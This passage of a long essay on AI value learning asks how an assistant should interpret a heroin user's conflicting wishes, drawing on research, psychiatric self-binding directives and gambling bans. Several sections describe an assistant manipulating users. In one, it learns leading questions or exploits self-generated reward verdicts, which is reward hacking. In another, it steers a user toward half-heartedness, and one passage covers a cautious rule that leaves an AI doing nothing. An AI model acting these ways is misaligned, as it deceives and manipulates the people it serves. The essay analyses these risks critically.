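Many preferences are also conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives examples such as wanting to believe a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it, or wanting to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters. Some people would keep a belief despite strong evidence against it but give it up if most of their friends did. Martin might say that if he still misses heroin after a year without it, the system should start counting heroin as something he wants.

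When a preference depends on a condition, the system can change what it is supposed to learn by causing that condition to be met. If Martin wants to believe whatever a long and convincing argument supports, a sufficiently persuasive system can give him almost any belief. Armstrong would therefore accept a conditional preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could satisfy its condition. That rule excludes Martin's request about a year without heroin, even though the request is sensible because the period is so long.

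### Using the answer to choose the model

Steiner liked Armstrong's outline better than most proposals for value learning, but he thought it relied too much on parts that humans had designed by hand. He also doubted that more levels would make a system safer, since people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. His own approach feeds the inferred preferences back into the choice of model:

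1. Begin with several models of the person and a rule for choosing between them, such as preferring models that predict well for their size and describe something like an agent.
2. Use the chosen model to infer what the person wants, including how they want others to model them.
3. Change the rule to reflect those preferences.
4. Choose a model again with the new rule, and repeat.

The process may settle on a model in which the person approves of how the system chose it. Such a model is a fixed point, because another round of the process would not change it. The system can keep a separate, more accurate model for predicting what Martin will do.

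The result can depend heavily on where the process starts. Suppose *c* is the share of weight that the system gives to Martin's craving. The higher *c* is, the more readily the system believes what he says on Friday and puts his words on Monday down to pressure from his family. A toy rule for this, which is only an illustration, is

next *c* = 3*c*² − 2*c*³

This is the chance that at least two of three random draws favour the craving when each does so with probability *c*, so it increases the lead of whichever side is already ahead.

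| Round | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Both systems have the same log of Martin's behaviour and the same rule for revising their models. One ends up giving the craving no weight and the other all the weight, and each finds that Martin approves of its model. Only a system that starts with a weight of exactly 0.5 stays there. Close to 0.5, each round of revision increases the distance from it by about half, so 0.51 becomes 0.515.

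Some loops converge to the same value wherever they start. Suppose the next *c* is instead 0.1 + *c*/2. A system that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.3 and then 0.25, while one that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.4 and then 0.3, and both approach 0.2. This happens because half of each new estimate comes from evidence that the system interprets the same way whatever it currently believes. But someone had to decide that this evidence supports a value of 0.2, and that decision is another normative assumption.

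*Goodhart: Endgame* accepts that the approach is self-referential. Steiner only wants the system to arrive at values that one could reasonably attribute to a person. He also thinks some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable. A system has to start with the idea of learning what humans want, rather than what evolution "wants", and it can't get that idea from human preferences before it has decided to consult them. He lists as an unsolved problem how simple the starting point can be.

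This is a good defence when many sensible starting points lead to similar results, because the circularity then does little harm. It is weaker for Martin, because sensible observers disagree about whether he wants heroin, so both ends of the table fall within the range that Steiner would accept. Designers could at least run the loop from several starting points and compare the results. If the results differed, they would know that their choice of first model, rather than Martin's preferences, had determined the outcome.

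### How far repeated revision can go

People who act on their higher-order preferences may change those preferences too. Steiner compares the process to water flowing downhill. The water may stop in a nearby lake, which represents the same recognisable person with somewhat more consistent preferences. Or it may reach the ocean, which represents a state that many different people would end up in and that preserves little about any of them. A man might disown his laziness, then his need for rest, and eventually his enjoyment of anything that isn't work. He could approve of each step as he took it and still become someone he would originally have been appalled to become.

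One way to limit this is to treat each level of higher-order preferences as a correction to the level below and require the corrections to shrink quickly. Suppose the first correction moves *c* by 0.2 and each later one is at most half the size of the one before. However many levels there are, *c* can't move by more than 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + …, which is 0.4. Steiner prefers using corrections that converge in this way rather than searching for a fixed point that approves of itself. But the corrections implied by people's actual higher-order preferences may not shrink this quickly, and a designer who forced them to would be overriding some of those preferences.

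Steiner worries about sudden jumps as well as slow drift. Reading a textbook to learn a subject may change what someone wants to become in ways that have little to do with the subject. He considered averaging over the many ways a person might change themselves, but thought this would work only with a very rich representation of people. He compared it to neural networks that turn one face into another through images that all still look like faces. When a listener suggested that a state a single jump away might count as close to the original person, Steiner more or less agreed but said that distance was the problem.

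Armstrong tries to avoid repeated revision by synthesising a person's preferences at one time. He chose to express them as a utility function partly because a system with one is less likely to change its goals when it modifies itself. The choice of time then matters, since a synthesis of Martin's preferences on Friday evening would give heroin a large weight. Armstrong suggests averaging over a period instead, though a short period captures momentary urges and a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. He also acknowledges that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and he hasn't found a good way to allow for it in a synthesis that stays fixed.

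Armstrong's 2018 version did account for the future, weighting a value partly by how strongly the person would hold it in futures where they develop without undue influence from the AI. He imagines a dieter who sees himself as disciplined. The AI predicts that dieting will make him miserable and that he will soon give up and learn to accept his weaknesses, so it gives his present wish for discipline a low weight. Applied to Martin, the same rule could discount his wish to quit just when he most needs support, but only if the system expected him to stop wanting to quit. A man who relapses and still wants to quit has kept his higher-order preference.

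Looking ahead can also give the system a reason to interfere. Suppose it predicts that in a year Martin is equally likely to hold his wish to quit at full strength or to have dropped it. It therefore gives the wish half its weight, which matches neither future. If Martin also wants the system's account of him to agree with what he comes to want, the system could satisfy that preference by pushing him towards being half-hearted about quitting.

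*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues, which permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that an AI following this rule would probably often do nothing. With Martin, it would probably neither offer him money for heroin nor hold back his friend's message, since for each action some possible future Martin would object, but doing nothing would mean that the message reaches him.

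### What remains to be built

Armstrong's formulas are more precise than Steiner's loop, but they depend on quantities that nobody can yet compute. The 2018 version requires a definition of which futures count as free from undue influence, which Armstrong calls vitally important and unfinished. When a reader of the 2019 agenda asked how a machine could extend a preference for "positive conscious experiences" to any physical system, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't do it. He put the chance that the whole approach would lead to safe AI at a little over 10%, though he was 95% confident that some of its ideas would help other methods.

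*Synthesising divergent preferences* works through one example. An imaginary person is drawn to total utilitarianism, to equality and to examples from fiction, and also has a higher-order preference for simple models. Each preference has a weight, and the AI checks how the person would respond to well-known philosophical arguments before combining the preferences. The example helps clarify the method, but Armstrong chose all the preferences and their levels himself, whereas a real system would have to identify them in a real person.

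Steiner hadn't formalised his loop when a reader asked about it. He said any formula he wrote down would contain terms that merely hid the hard problems. One term would measure how closely a model of a person resembles an agent when combined with a rule for extracting preferences from it. Another would compare plans described in different concepts, such as "go dancing" and a list of muscle movements.

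The loop is also hard to add to an existing system. Engineers like to divide safety work among components, so one might prevent large side effects while another filters out obviously bad actions. But *Goodhart: Endgame* points out that people can have preferences about how the whole system operates, so every component would have to respond to them. Steiner thinks this might be easier for a system that models its own workings, because it could treat Martin's wish about how he is modelled much like any other wish about the world. Getting such a system to learn human preferences reliably is a separate problem.

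A related research programme sets out requirements for systems that learn values, learn how to learn values, and so on, with no level fixed in advance. Feedback at one level has to inform the others, since nobody could give separate feedback on infinitely many levels. An early technical proposal failed one of the main requirements, that the system should be able to revise how it interprets feedback, which is what Martin asks the system to do.

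As of 2026, no published system appears to adapt its method of inference to a person's wishes about how they are modelled. Recent theory mostly improves other parts of value learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, for example, studies learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and others whose choices approach noisy rationality over time. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring what these learners want and shows that other methods can have none. But the aim is still to infer one underlying reward function, and the learner has no say in how the observer interprets their mistakes.

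Kanwal and Tran come closer, because they put higher-order preferences into the mathematics. They model a person's preferences as layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, that change as the person interacts with an AI. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only through courses of action that satisfy certain constraints. Inner coherence limits the total conflict between layers over time:

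sum over time of (discount × disagreement between layers) ≤ an agreed limit

Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently. The constraints in Kanwal and Tran's model, which they call a sketch, govern how an AI may change Martin, but he is asking the AI to change how it interprets him.

The two constraints don't determine which way Martin should change either. An assistant could reduce the conflict between his layers by helping him lose the craving or by persuading him to stop minding it, and he might endorse either result afterwards. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. Those limits would have to rule out turning Martin into a willing addict.

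## Asking people how they want to be modelled

A system has to find out how Martin wants to be interpreted before it can use his view, and he may not have one yet. He has told a nurse that he wants to stop and a friend that he wants to get high, but nobody has asked him whether a machine should count heroin among the things he wants.

### Direct questions

The assistant could ask, "Do you want to quit?" A yes could mean any of the three things Steiner distinguished, from taking a pill to editing the assistant's code. The assistant would come closer by asking, "When I work out what you want, should I count the heroin?" But Martin might hear this as "Do you approve of heroin?" or "Should I stop watching out for your friend?" The assistant would then have to ask separately whether he wants to lose the craving, whether he wants it left unsatisfied and whether he wants it predicted.

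Direct questions are easy to ask and can bring out wishes that purchase records don't contain, but people risk nothing by answering. In *Supervised learning and self-modeling*, Steiner wonders whether someone who says "I wish I was more generous" has a picture of their own preferences in mind or is just saying something that sounds good. He imagines giving people access to a brain-rewriting machine licensed for curing smokers, and he expects them to use it in strange and complicated ways. Having people risk money, as with the savings accounts for Philippine smokers, is a stronger test of whether they want to stop, but it doesn't show how they want others to interpret their smoking.

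People also have an image to protect. Steiner, replying to a reader of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, wrote that this sometimes makes them say very foolish things about remote situations. Martin has an obvious reason to disown heroin in front of the nurse who controls his methadone, whether or not he means it.

Someone must also choose the questions. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so whoever picks a few of them relies on some theory of what people value. To find out whether a woman values integrity, an interviewer might ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure. The interviewer must already understand integrity to know that these questions reveal it. A designer who thinks of addiction as a matter of cravings will ask Martin about cravings, and may never learn what he thinks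 of a system that treats his oldest friend as a hazard.

### Short hypothetical questions

People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about music, but could say what music they like as soon as a friend asked. Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these accessible preferences by what a person would think after a short prompt, such as a question, an email or something on a background television. The prompt has to be the first in a limited period, perhaps a week, so that it brings out an unrehearsed reaction and changes the person as little as possible.

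A one-step hypothetical presents a problem the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong describes this as the first tentative step towards Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, because people consider a new case but aren't imagined to be any smarter. Martin might be asked, "Your bank sends customers a list of what they love most, ranked by how much they spend. Does heroin belong on yours?" Nearly every question about how one wants to be modelled is new in this way. Armstrong expects one-step hypotheticals to produce more contradictions than everyday questions do, so the answers are less reliable.

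*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade. One could take the average, give extra weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them, or decide that the person is most themselves in the morning. Armstrong would use the person's higher-order preferences to choose among these options. This is reasonable for violins, but Martin's answers about the bank's list would probably vary with the time of day too, and the assistant can't use his higher-order preferences to choose between them, because those preferences are what it was asking about.

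Armstrong thinks that in practice a system could ask one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the rest of the data. A reader asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. Both could be right about different people. Martin's tenth answer might be wiser than his first, or he might have picked up from the assistant which answer seemed to be expected, and it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

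A system that can ask only a few questions can look for patterns in how the person responds on other subjects. If someone reacts to the word "handmade" whatever the object is, the system can correct for that reaction in a single answer about a violin. If Martin disowns his betting and late-night scrolling in the morning but defends both at night, the assistant can guess, before asking, that his answers about heroin will change in the same way.

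### Interviews about what matters in a choice

Interviews go in the opposite direction, using many questions to find out why someone chose as they did. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, starts with what people pay attention to when they look for options. Someone who makes a witty remark at work decided much earlier to be on the lookout for witty things to say, and Edelman thinks this earlier decision reveals more about them than the remark does. He calls it an attentional policy. His interview has three stages:

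1. Check that the person really has the policy. Someone who looks for chances to be open with friends should be able to describe several recent ones, including some they passed up, and to say when openness would be out of place.
2. Find out whether the policy is only a means to an end. Drivers watch the road to avoid crashing, and would happily let a machine do it. Someone who is honest with friends because honesty is part of friendship wouldn't send a clone to be honest for them.
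3. Check that the policy guided the choice in question. Edelman's example is Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would have considered many kinds of option. If she considered only jobs, and any job would have done, she was looking for a way to feed her children.

Edelman calls a choice meaningful if it expresses a policy that the person values for its own sake, and he suggests that recommender systems should count only those choices.

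Suppose an interviewer asks Martin what he was looking for on Friday between meeting his friend and buying heroin. If he wanted the fastest way to stop the craving, and a pill that stopped it would have pleased him just as much, the purchase isn't a meaningful choice, and a system using Edelman's rule would leave it out. If a heroin user loves the ritual and the company, and wouldn't hand either to a clone, the purchase is a meaningful choice and the system would include it. The interviewer therefore has a real chance of distinguishing Frankfurt's willing addict from his unwilling one, which no one could do from a log of purchases.

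But people may want a choice counted even if it wasn't meaningful. Janet's job wasn't a meaningful choice, yet she needs the money and would be furious if a job site treated her as uninterested in work. Edelman partly allows for this by suggesting that the interviewer ask whether she wishes her situation had been different. He also concedes that his method requires more introspection and eloquence than simply choosing does, and that the answers are much harder to verify. He says he isn't claiming that the interviews would work at the scale of a recommender system.

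Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected judgements about values from a representative sample of Americans. They described each value on a short "values card" and asked people which of two values was wiser in a particular context. A value counted as wiser if it clarified what was important about the other, or balanced it with something else that mattered. People found this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moved from one value to the other, and participants answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. The votes form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to wiser ones.

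Random voting would probably have produced a graph with many cycles, in which A is wiser than B, B is wiser than C and C is wiser than A, but this graph contained only one small cycle. This is good evidence that the participants shared some idea of what counts as a gain in wisdom, but weaker evidence that they held these views before they took part, because Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to imply that the person had become wiser. Some of the graph's coherence may also have come from GPT-4.

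The same method could test opinions about modelling. A story might describe a man who at first wants his phone to give him whatever he reaches for, and later wants it to ignore what he reaches for during a craving. Votes on that story would show what most people think of the change, but Martin might disagree.

### Showing someone two models of themselves

An assistant could instead describe Martin to himself in two ways and ask which description is fair. The reader who debated with Steiner proposed something similar: a system would find every reasonable generalisation from what a person has said, invent cases on which those generalisations disagree, and ask about these cases until few candidates remained. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning. It needs some adjustment for Martin, because the two readings of him differ only over what the assistant should do, so the descriptions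 have to include that:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | You met your friend, you wanted heroin more than anything else, and you got it. | You met your friend, a craving took over, and you did something you didn't want to do. |
| The clinic | On Monday mornings you want treatment. | You want treatment all week. |
| Your friend's next message | I'll show it to you straight away. | I'll hold it until the morning. |

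Suppose Martin reads these descriptions. He immediately picks the second, but then objects to it. "It makes me sound like a robot," he says. "I knew what I was doing. I just didn't want to be doing it." The assistant offers to write "you gave in to a craving you would rather not have", and he accepts. It then asks whether he would still call the second description fairer if the assistant would treat the message the same way under both. He says yes, because he doesn't like the idea of anything, even a phone, recording heroin as one of his favourite things.

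The assistant asks whether it should also stop expecting Martin to buy heroin on Fridays. "God, no," he says. "Expect it. That's the whole point." Finally, he complains that both descriptions treat his friend as a trigger. They have known each other since school, and Martin would like his friend's messages to count as messages from a friend, at least when they arrive before noon.

The question about treating the message the same way is the most useful one here. Without it, we couldn't tell whether Martin chose the second description only because he wanted the message held, while thinking the first was closer to the truth. His answer shows that he cares about the interpretation as well as what the assistant does with it. The complaint about his friend is also useful because it shows that neither description was good enough, which we wouldn't have learned from a simple vote for one of them.

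A choice between two descriptions still depends on who wrote them. These two leave out account C, in which Martin wants heroin and goes to the clinic because his family pressures him. If C were true, he might never mention it to an assistant that hadn't raised it, especially if his sister could read the conversation. An unfair alternative would also make almost any description look fair. People may call a description fair because it is kind. The assistant could check for this by sometimes including a flattering but plainly false description, such as "you've never really been tempted", and seeing whether he rejects it.

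On Friday evening Martin might read the same two descriptions, choose the first and tell the assistant to stop psychoanalysing him.

### Questions that create their own answers

Before that Monday, Martin had no opinion about whether a phone should list heroin among his favourite things. Now he has one and might defend it to other people. The assistant may have uncovered something he already felt, or he may have made up an answer on the spot and become attached to it.

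A reader raised this problem about Armstrong's hypotheticals, suggesting that someone might answer a question about Neanderthal rights at random and later invent reasons for the answer. Armstrong accepted that the questions partly reveal preferences and partly force a choice, but he expected the answers, and the pattern of contradictions between them, to contain a lot of information. He thought later rationalisation was irrelevant because his ideal system estimates what the person would have said and never asks most of the questions, which doesn't solve the problem for an assistant that does ask them.

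Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the wording of a question can change people's answers even when their goals are fixed. They taught people a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. People can judge a route by the points it collects or by how good its decisions are, and the two can conflict. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons has to assume how they judge, so the experimenters tried to get participants to judge in the way the algorithm assumed.

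| What participants received | People in each group | Moved towards judging by points? | Moved towards judging by decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant number for each route, on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in how to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, followed by a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | Too little to be sure |

The control group in the last row saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In another version, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, 10 people answered a question intended to make them consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The question instead moved them significantly towards judging by decisions. With nine or ten people in a group, a few unusual participants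 could produce a small shift, but the larger effects of showing people the numbers are harder to dismiss.

In most versions, algorithms that learned from the influenced answers recovered the game's goals better. This approach made sense in the game because the experimenters had set the goals and could check the result, but nobody can do that with Martin. Suppose he compares a Friday when he used heroin and felt wonderful with one when he went home and slept badly. He may choose the heroin if the assistant asks which evening turned out better, and going home if it asks on which evening he decided better. Both questions are honest, but choosing which one to ask partly determines how the assistant models him.

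Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. This would make most surveys unreliable. It does less harm when the question is how someone wants to be modelled, because Martin's answer is supposed to be partly an instruction. But the assistant should then treat it as an instruction, not as evidence about what he felt on Friday.

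### When the system gains from a particular answer

A badly worded question might bias an answer by accident, but a system whose reward depends on the answer has an incentive to bias it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers reward the assistant whenever Martin confirms its description of him. If it asks neutrally, he chooses the second description 60% of the time, so guessing that description earns the reward 60% of the time. If it asks "You don't really want to be an addict, do you?", he agrees 95% of the time. Training would favour the leading question even if no engineer had thought of it.

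Rewarding the assistant for satisfying his wants creates a different incentive. Suppose it can help him abstain on only 40% of Fridays but can get him heroin nearly every time. It then earns more reward if he says he wants heroin, and it can make that answer more likely without lying to him, just by asking on a Friday.

Steiner describes in *New year, new research agenda post* how this could go unnoticed. If designers assume that nobody can manipulate people, an AI that maximises what people seem to want will become extremely manipulative. People rate its deceptions highly, so it calculates that they love being deceived. Correcting this means treating some of their choices as ones they don't endorse. But which influences a person would reject itself depends on their higher-order preferences. If the assistant shows Martin a photograph of his sister before asking about heroin, he might see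 this as a helpful reminder or as a dirty trick, and the assistant needs to know which before it can trust his answer.

Armstrong's rule in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, to use only data that the system could not have influenced, would stop the assistant from steering the answer. But people seldom volunteer opinions about how they want to be modelled, so Martin's old records would contain few. Once he has used the assistant for a year, it will have influenced all his recent records to some degree, so the rule would exclude them. Other influences have also shaped the records, including his dealer's sales talk and the advertising in his social media feed.

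A system could avoid disturbing Martin by estimating his answers instead of asking for them, and Armstrong notes that a system with a good enough model of someone's brain could simulate the replies. But if the model were poor, the simulated replies would mostly reflect the system's own assumptions.

Designers could also prevent the part of the system that earns the reward from controlling the questions. Martin or his clinic could write them in advance, and a coin toss could determine whether the assistant asks on Monday or Friday. The assistant would then gain nothing by preparing a leading question or waiting for a convenient evening. Fixed wording can still bias the answers, but the bias won't grow as the system learns. The coin toss is less satisfactory because, if Martin's answer depends on the day, chance determines what the assistant believes he wants. Asking on both days avoids this,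 but the assistant may then get two conflicting answers.

### Getting a language model to act on the answer

Even if the assistant obtains a clear answer without steering it, Steiner's complaint still applies that language models can describe such wishes more easily than they can act on them. One might try to fix this by letting a model grade itself. It could write what Martin would think on Monday of how the assistant treated him on Friday, and engineers could use those verdicts as rewards. In *Supervised learning and self-modeling*, Steiner considers a similar scheme for ethical questions and doubts that it would work, because training would strongly reward behaviour that exploits flaws in the verdicts. For example, the assistant might learn to praise Martin's progress in terms that the imaginary Martin always likes.

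Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested something close to Steiner's remark. They showed language models a series of choices by one user, who might always choose AI agents that avoid harm and use formal language over agents that promote justice and use informal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the pairings were swapped, between an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. A model that had generalised the value rather than the style would predict the informal agent.

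Each of nine models answered 12,000 such questions. On average they followed the value 30% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Seeing 40 examples of the user's choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average fell to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the style.

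Ashkinaze and colleagues compare deep values to Frankfurt's second-order desires and shallow preferences to first-order ones, but the two distinctions don't always match. A person can endorse a taste for formal language and disown a sense of duty, as Huck might one day disown his. The choices also fit both explanations perfectly, as Martin's purchases do, so a model that follows the style hasn't contradicted the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value.

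One version of the test avoids this objection by explicitly telling the models to generalise the deep value, which is roughly what Martin means when he says, "Go by what I care about, not by what I happened to buy." The average rose to 33%. In a separate check, the models did well when the prompt named the values involved, which supports Steiner's remark because it shows they understood such values well enough. They were bad at inferring the value from a person's choices, even when they knew they should look for one.

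All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Claude Opus 4.5 used written instructions well in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, but those instructions described what people wanted and didn't ask the model to reinterpret their past behaviour. For now, telling his assistant "I want my sister to be able to rely on me" would probably help Martin more than telling it how to interpret his Fridays.

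## Conflicting and harmful requests about how one is modelled

Suppose Martin asks his assistant on Monday morning not to count his craving for heroin among the things he wants. On Friday evening he withdraws the request, saying he made it only because he had just seen the nurse and felt ashamed, and that heroin should count like anything else he enjoys. Both requests are about how to model him, and he means both, but the assistant can't follow both when his friend's message arrives.

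### Which day should win

One rule for conflicting requests is to follow the earlier one. Homer's Ulysses relied on it when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he shouted once he heard the Sirens. But the same rule would hold people to instructions they have outgrown. *Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions that young people don't want to have the preferences they should expect to have when they are old. If a man of 25 asked his assistant to ignore any future wish for a quiet life, it would still ignore that wish when he was 70.

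Following the later request avoids this, but it makes Monday's request useless at the only time it matters. It also gives the decision to anyone who can keep Martin talking until he changes his mind.

Trusting Martin's calmer self may not help him, because heroin is a sedative and he is probably at his calmest just after injecting it. Trusting his more stable view doesn't help either, because he has used heroin for six years and attended the clinic for a few weeks. That rule would reject any recent change of heart, including the good ones.

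The assistant could look for an arrangement that both versions of Martin accept. Perhaps he would agree on either day that it should deliver the message along with a note that his sister is free that evening. Such an arrangement is hard to object to when it exists. But a person in a manic episode may refuse every restriction, and requiring both versions to agree would then give the manic one a veto.

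*Learning (meta-)preferences* also observes that addicts who want to carry on might have wanted never to start, if asked beforehand. A Martin who had never touched heroin would surely reject it, but he would know nothing about what giving it up is like, so he would be a poor judge of how much help the real Martin needs.

Friday's complaint about shame may be true, but that doesn't make Monday's request a mistake, since a man who is ashamed of letting his sister down may have good reason to be. The assistant could check whether he makes the same request when nobody from the clinic or his family will hear about it.

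### People who bind themselves in advance

Psychiatric patients face a similar disagreement. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a patient tells clinicians to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked 932 people with the condition whether it was a good idea for a care plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it while ill; 77% thought so and 10% did not. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 411 of those said illness distorts their thinking.

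Some respondents' answers are in effect preferences about how they are modelled. One respondent becomes suicidal in every episode and is then convinced that the plans to die are true desires. The respondent wanted clinicians to "take my advance plans as my true wishes".

The survey probably overstates support. Only about 6% of the people who received it completed it, and respondents were told at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But about a third of the 565 respondents had experienced involuntary detention, including 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents, so the support doesn't come only from people who have never faced compulsion.

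Of the 65 opponents, 26 said that their thinking while ill is valid too. One respondent enjoys being manic, gets important things done in that state, and does far more damage when severely depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of the mania as well as the depression. Evidently a person can want others to respect the excited self, and the calm self does not always disown it.

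Many more people approve of directives than sign them. The Netherlands has had a law on them since 2008, but van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe very low uptake. They interviewed seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most thought the directives increased patients' control over their care, which is unsurprising because the patients were invited through clinicians who had helped to write directives. The practical difficulties they described are more informative. One patient's directive allows "a bit of excitement", and she finds it hard to tell when excitement has become the start of mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that something was wrong. Staff who had seen the patient the day before disagreed, but within weeks the sister was proved right. Martin's assistant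 would have the same trouble deciding whether he was craving heroin or just pleased to hear from a friend.

Courts are also slow, and Martin usually buys within the hour. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed care immediately, but authorisation still took longer than the expected three days.

### How far the law lets people go

Many lawyers and ethicists would let a directive take effect only once the patient has lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a model of this kind. That model suits bipolar disorder, in which people often lose capacity during an episode and regain it afterwards, but not Martin, who can explain on Friday what heroin is, what it costs and what it might do to him. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with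 borderline personality disorder* points out that Ulysses contracts, which some writers also recommend for substance use, are usually meant to bind people who are most likely still legally competent.

Even supporters of self-binding directives disagree about whether a signer may revoke one. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, defines the directives as irrevocable in the circumstances they are written for, though German law has no explicit provision for them. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants countries to abolish involuntary treatment but also supports everyone's right to plan ahead, and both principles apply to a patient who plans ahead for involuntary treatment.

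Norway and Denmark have laws specifically for drug users. Johansen, Langøien and colleagues (2026), in *Tilbakehold og bruk av tvang i institusjon overfor personer med rusmiddelproblematikk*, explain that a Norwegian who enters an institution voluntarily can agree in writing that staff may hold them for up to three weeks after they withdraw consent. Staff may not treat the person against their will. Denmark's act of 1992, printed in the parliamentary record Folketingstidende (1992), limited each detention to 14 days and the total to two months.

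Few people seem to want these contracts. Danish officials expected 5 to 10 drug users a year to sign a contract once councils had to offer them, according to Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 6 (ad L 169)* (2007), a reply to a parliamentary committee. Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om tilbageholdelse af stofmisbrugere i behandling*, the consolidated act from 2017, requires councils to offer a contract to pregnant drug users and lets each council decide whether to use the law for anyone else.

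It is unclear whether holding people helps them. Johansen and colleagues reviewed 46 publications on compulsion in Scandinavian institutions. Many patients improved for a while, but relapse was common and the risk of death was high, particularly just after discharge. The studies couldn't show whether compulsion worked better or worse than voluntary care. They also mostly concern compulsion in general, so they provide little evidence about people who agreed to it beforehand. Many patients who had entered "voluntarily" reported pressure to consent, which is similar to Martin's complaint that he signed up out of shame.

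One defence of overruling people is that they will later be glad of it. *Perceived coercion to enter treatment among involuntarily and voluntarily admitted patients* describes this as an assumption behind the view that authorities should act like substitute parents. Gergel and colleagues cite a few small studies in which a substantial proportion of psychiatric patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified. Drug users in the Scandinavian studies were more divided. Some found compulsion degrading, some found it necessary, and many described it as both. Later approval is also a risky standard for an AI that can influence whether people come to approve.

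### Gambling bans

Gambling self-exclusion is closer to what Martin asks of his assistant, since no psychiatrist or judge has to decide anything on the night. A gambler signs up, and casinos or websites must then turn them away. *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* (Turner, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports that signing up is often a gambler's first serious attempt at control. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* (Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) compared 87 excluded gamblers in Switzerland with 259 others and found differences in income, debt and the severity of their gambling problems.

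Many try to get round the ban. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a programme covering several venues in which about a third of members gambled at a place they had excluded themselves from. In another study, a fifth tried to breach the ban, and their symptoms improved less over six months than those of people who complied. These figures don't measure how many had changed their minds. A man who slips into a casino may still be glad that the ban exists, just as Martin may buy heroin without withdrawing Monday's request. Those who complied did so mainly because they feared embarrassment if staff caught them, a fear that a phone can't easily reproduce.

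The length of the ban seems to matter. In *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling*, most British online casino players who chose a short ban gambled again during the study and bet about as much as before. Only a minority returned after a long ban. But players chose the length themselves, so those who chose long bans may have been more determined to stop.

Self-exclusion looks less effective when self-excluders are compared with similar gamblers than when their own gambling is compared before and after. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* analysed seven years of accounts from one website and found lasting benefits overall. Among the heaviest players, however, self-exclusion reduced time spent but not money spent, partly because heavy players who never excluded themselves also cut down. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local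 Level*, a review of reviews, found the evidence on effectiveness inconclusive, although self-excluders generally report that they benefit.

As with the Philippine savings accounts, signing up for a gambling ban doesn't prove that someone disowns the desire to gamble. Some of the Swedish users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* had joined partly to show other people that they were willing to quit. Users also wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once a ban ended.

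### Withdrawing a request, but not on a Friday

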